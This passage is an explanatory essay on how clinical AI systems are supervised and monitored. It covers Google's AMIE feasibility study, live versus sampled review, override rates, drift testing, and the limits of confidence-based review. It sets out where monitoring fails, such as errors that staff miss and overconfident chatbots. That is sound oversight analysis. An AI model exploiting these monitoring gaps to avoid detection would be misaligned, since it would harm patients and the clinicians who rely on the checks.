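Google has introduced AMIE, the system whose readable output Zohny counted as a form of transparency, to patients far more gradually. After several studies with actors, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested it with 100 adults at a Boston primary care clinic between April and November 2025. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and history, then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician. People checked its work at several points:

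| When | Who checked | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | Clinic triage staff | Every patient | Only patients who didn't need emergency care could take part |
| During the chat | One of seven physicians, by shared screen | Every message | No chats stopped, three remarks to patients |
| After the first ten patients | Study staff | All the data so far, including transcripts | No change to the protocol |
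| Before the appointment | The treating clinician | Transcript and summary | In 16 of 60 survey responses, the clinician hadn't had a chance to read them |
| Eight weeks later | Three physicians | 98 patients' charts | AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 88 cases |

The supervising physician had to stop the chat if there was an immediate risk of harm to anyone, if the chat seriously distressed the patient or could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. None of this happened in the 100 chats. The true rate of chats that should be stopped could still be about 3%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰). The study also excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints, and no participant needed emergency care, so it can't show how AMIE would handle the kind of case that ChatGPT Health got wrong.

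The three remarks add information that a count of stopped chats leaves out. One supervisor asked further questions to rule out an emergency, and another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's statement that the patient's past surgery was still to come. That mistake did no harm, but an agent that confuses past and future surgery could give another patient dangerous advice, such as when to stop a blood thinner.

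The diagnostic result isn't fully independent, because AMIE may have influenced the final diagnoses it was compared with. The three physicians who reviewed the charts didn't see AMIE's output, but the treating clinicians had received its list of possible diagnoses. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it could have matched AMIE's list because AMIE had influenced the clinician. In 57% of survey responses, clinicians who had read the material said that it had definitely or probably changed what they did.

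Halfway through the study, the researchers replaced AMIE's underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because the system had become slow. They expected little loss of quality, and the main results combine both halves. Each model was therefore used in only about 50 chats, and the rate of chats that should be stopped could be about 6% for either model. A hospital that changes the model under an approved agent has the same problem, because part of the agent's safety record was collected with the old model.

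AMIE also recorded its reasoning between messages, including its current list of diagnoses and an estimate of how likely each one was. Its confidence rose as the chats went on, whether or not its diagnosis was right. Brodeur and colleagues didn't show these traces to the treating clinicians, mainly because they were too long to read before an appointment. They conclude that giving physicians the traces is unlikely to improve diagnosis. Their data can't establish this, since no clinician saw a trace, but the finding about confidence suggests that readers would struggle to tell good traces from bad ones.

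Google's next step is a nationwide randomised study of AMIE with Included Health, an American telemedicine company. The American Hospital Association's *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI* (2026) reports that the study was announced in February 2026, and Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes it as ongoing. A study with a comparison group could show whether patients do better with AMIE than without it, which the Boston study was not designed to do.

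### Checking every case or a sample

Brodeur and colleagues also summarise how other developers supervise systems that talk to patients. A physician rates every reply by Mo, a chatbot from the company Alan, within 15 minutes. Staff monitor every response from Therabot, a therapy chatbot, and contact the patient if a response is inappropriate. Hippocratic AI restricts its agents to low-risk tasks that don't involve diagnosis and has them hand over to nurses.

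Live supervision like AMIE's can prevent harm because the physician can interrupt. A rating 15 minutes later takes less of the physician's time but may come after the patient has acted. Neither method saves much labour while people check every conversation, so developers will want to switch to checking a sample. How soon they can switch depends on the risk they will accept. If a system completes n chats without a serious problem, the true rate of serious problems is probably below about 3 ÷ n. A hospital that wants to be reasonably sure of fewer than one serious problem per 1,000 chats would need about 3,000 in a row without one, all with the same model and similar patients.

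Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, reverses the roles. Its clinicians make the decisions, and a language model called AI Consult checks those decisions at key points as the clinicians fill in the patient's record. In one case, a red warning helped a clinician notice and remove an unnecessary antibiotic. If the model misses an error, the patient is no worse off than without the model. But a false warning can do harm if it persuades the clinician to abandon a sound decision.

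### What monitoring can detect

Once a system is in use, a hospital can track patient outcomes, how often staff override the system's advice, and whether its behaviour changes. These measures don't depend on the agent's own account of its reasoning, but each misses some problems.

Outcomes are the most important measure and often the hardest to interpret. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes an American study that compared a COVID-19 triage tool's advice with what patients did over the next 48 hours. Sixteen patients went to an emergency department, including two whom the tool had not advised to go. But 53% of the patients it classified as emergencies had no emergency visit. The visit records alone can't show whether the tool was wrong about these patients or they ignored its advice.

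An unsound step can also escape notice because it rarely does harm. Suppose the antibiotic agent doses 1,000 patients a month, half of them women, and always leaves out the factor for women. Perhaps 50 women get double the right dose, and two of them have a serious side effect as a result. If ten patients a month normally have such side effects, the total rises to 12, which is well within chance variation. But the faulty step is in every woman's trace, whether or not it changed her dose, so someone who recalculated the clearance in five randomly chosen traces would have a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of including at least one woman and finding the error.

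Overrides show where staff disagreed with the agent. They don't reveal errors that staff failed to notice, and automation bias makes such errors more likely. A falling override rate could mean that the agent has improved or that staff have stopped checking. A hospital could distinguish between the two by having a second clinician review a random sample of cases in which staff accepted the agent's recommendation, without seeing the agent's answer.

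Reviewing only the cases in which the agent states low confidence can miss serious errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their ratings, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency.

The easiest way to detect drift, a change in a system's behaviour over time, is to rerun the same test cases after every update. However, a hospital may not know when an update has happened. Xiao and colleagues could see only the model name displayed on each website, so the companies could have changed the exact version, hidden instructions or safety settings without their knowledge. They asked every question twice, several days apart, and the clinical quality of the two responses was consistent for 94% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5 and 85% with Grok 4.1. Because hidden changes were possible,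 they declined to attribute the differences to randomness alone. A hospital could reduce this problem by requiring notice of updates in its contract and by running its test cases on a schedule even when no update is announced.

Tests run after an update should compare the agent's logs as well as its answers. An agent that recommends antibiotic doses might give the same dose in every test case after an update but open the patient's medicine list in 80% of runs instead of 98%. Its accuracy would look unchanged until a patient's other medicines affected the correct dose.

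### Few traces from real use

Outsiders can rarely check any of this, because developers and hospitals seldom publish traces from systems in use. Ramaswamy and colleagues released all 960 responses from ChatGPT Health, which let Fraile Navarro's group re-examine the result, but the patients were invented. Because AMIE's patients were real, hospital staff had to remove identifying details from every transcript by hand before Google could analyse them. Google has kept AMIE's code and exact prompts private, citing safety and its reliance on internal infrastructure.

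Public incident records don't fill the gap. The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, classifies the vignette study as an incident in which use of the product led to harm (OECD, *Study Finds ChatGPT Health AI Fails in Emergency Medical Triage*, 2026). The entry's text, which is labelled as AI-generated, treats errors about fictional patients as injuries to real people.

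Published studies of real patients are also scarce. Alamoudi and colleagues searched for prospective studies of AI triage in primary care up to November 2025 and found four that qualified, all of which tested tools with fixed rules rather than language models. None assessed adverse events or followed patients long term. In a Dutch study of a triage app, 4,456 people answered the researchers' questions, but the researchers compared the app's advice with a nurse's for only 126 of them. The app had under-triaged 14 of those 126, none with life-threatening symptoms.
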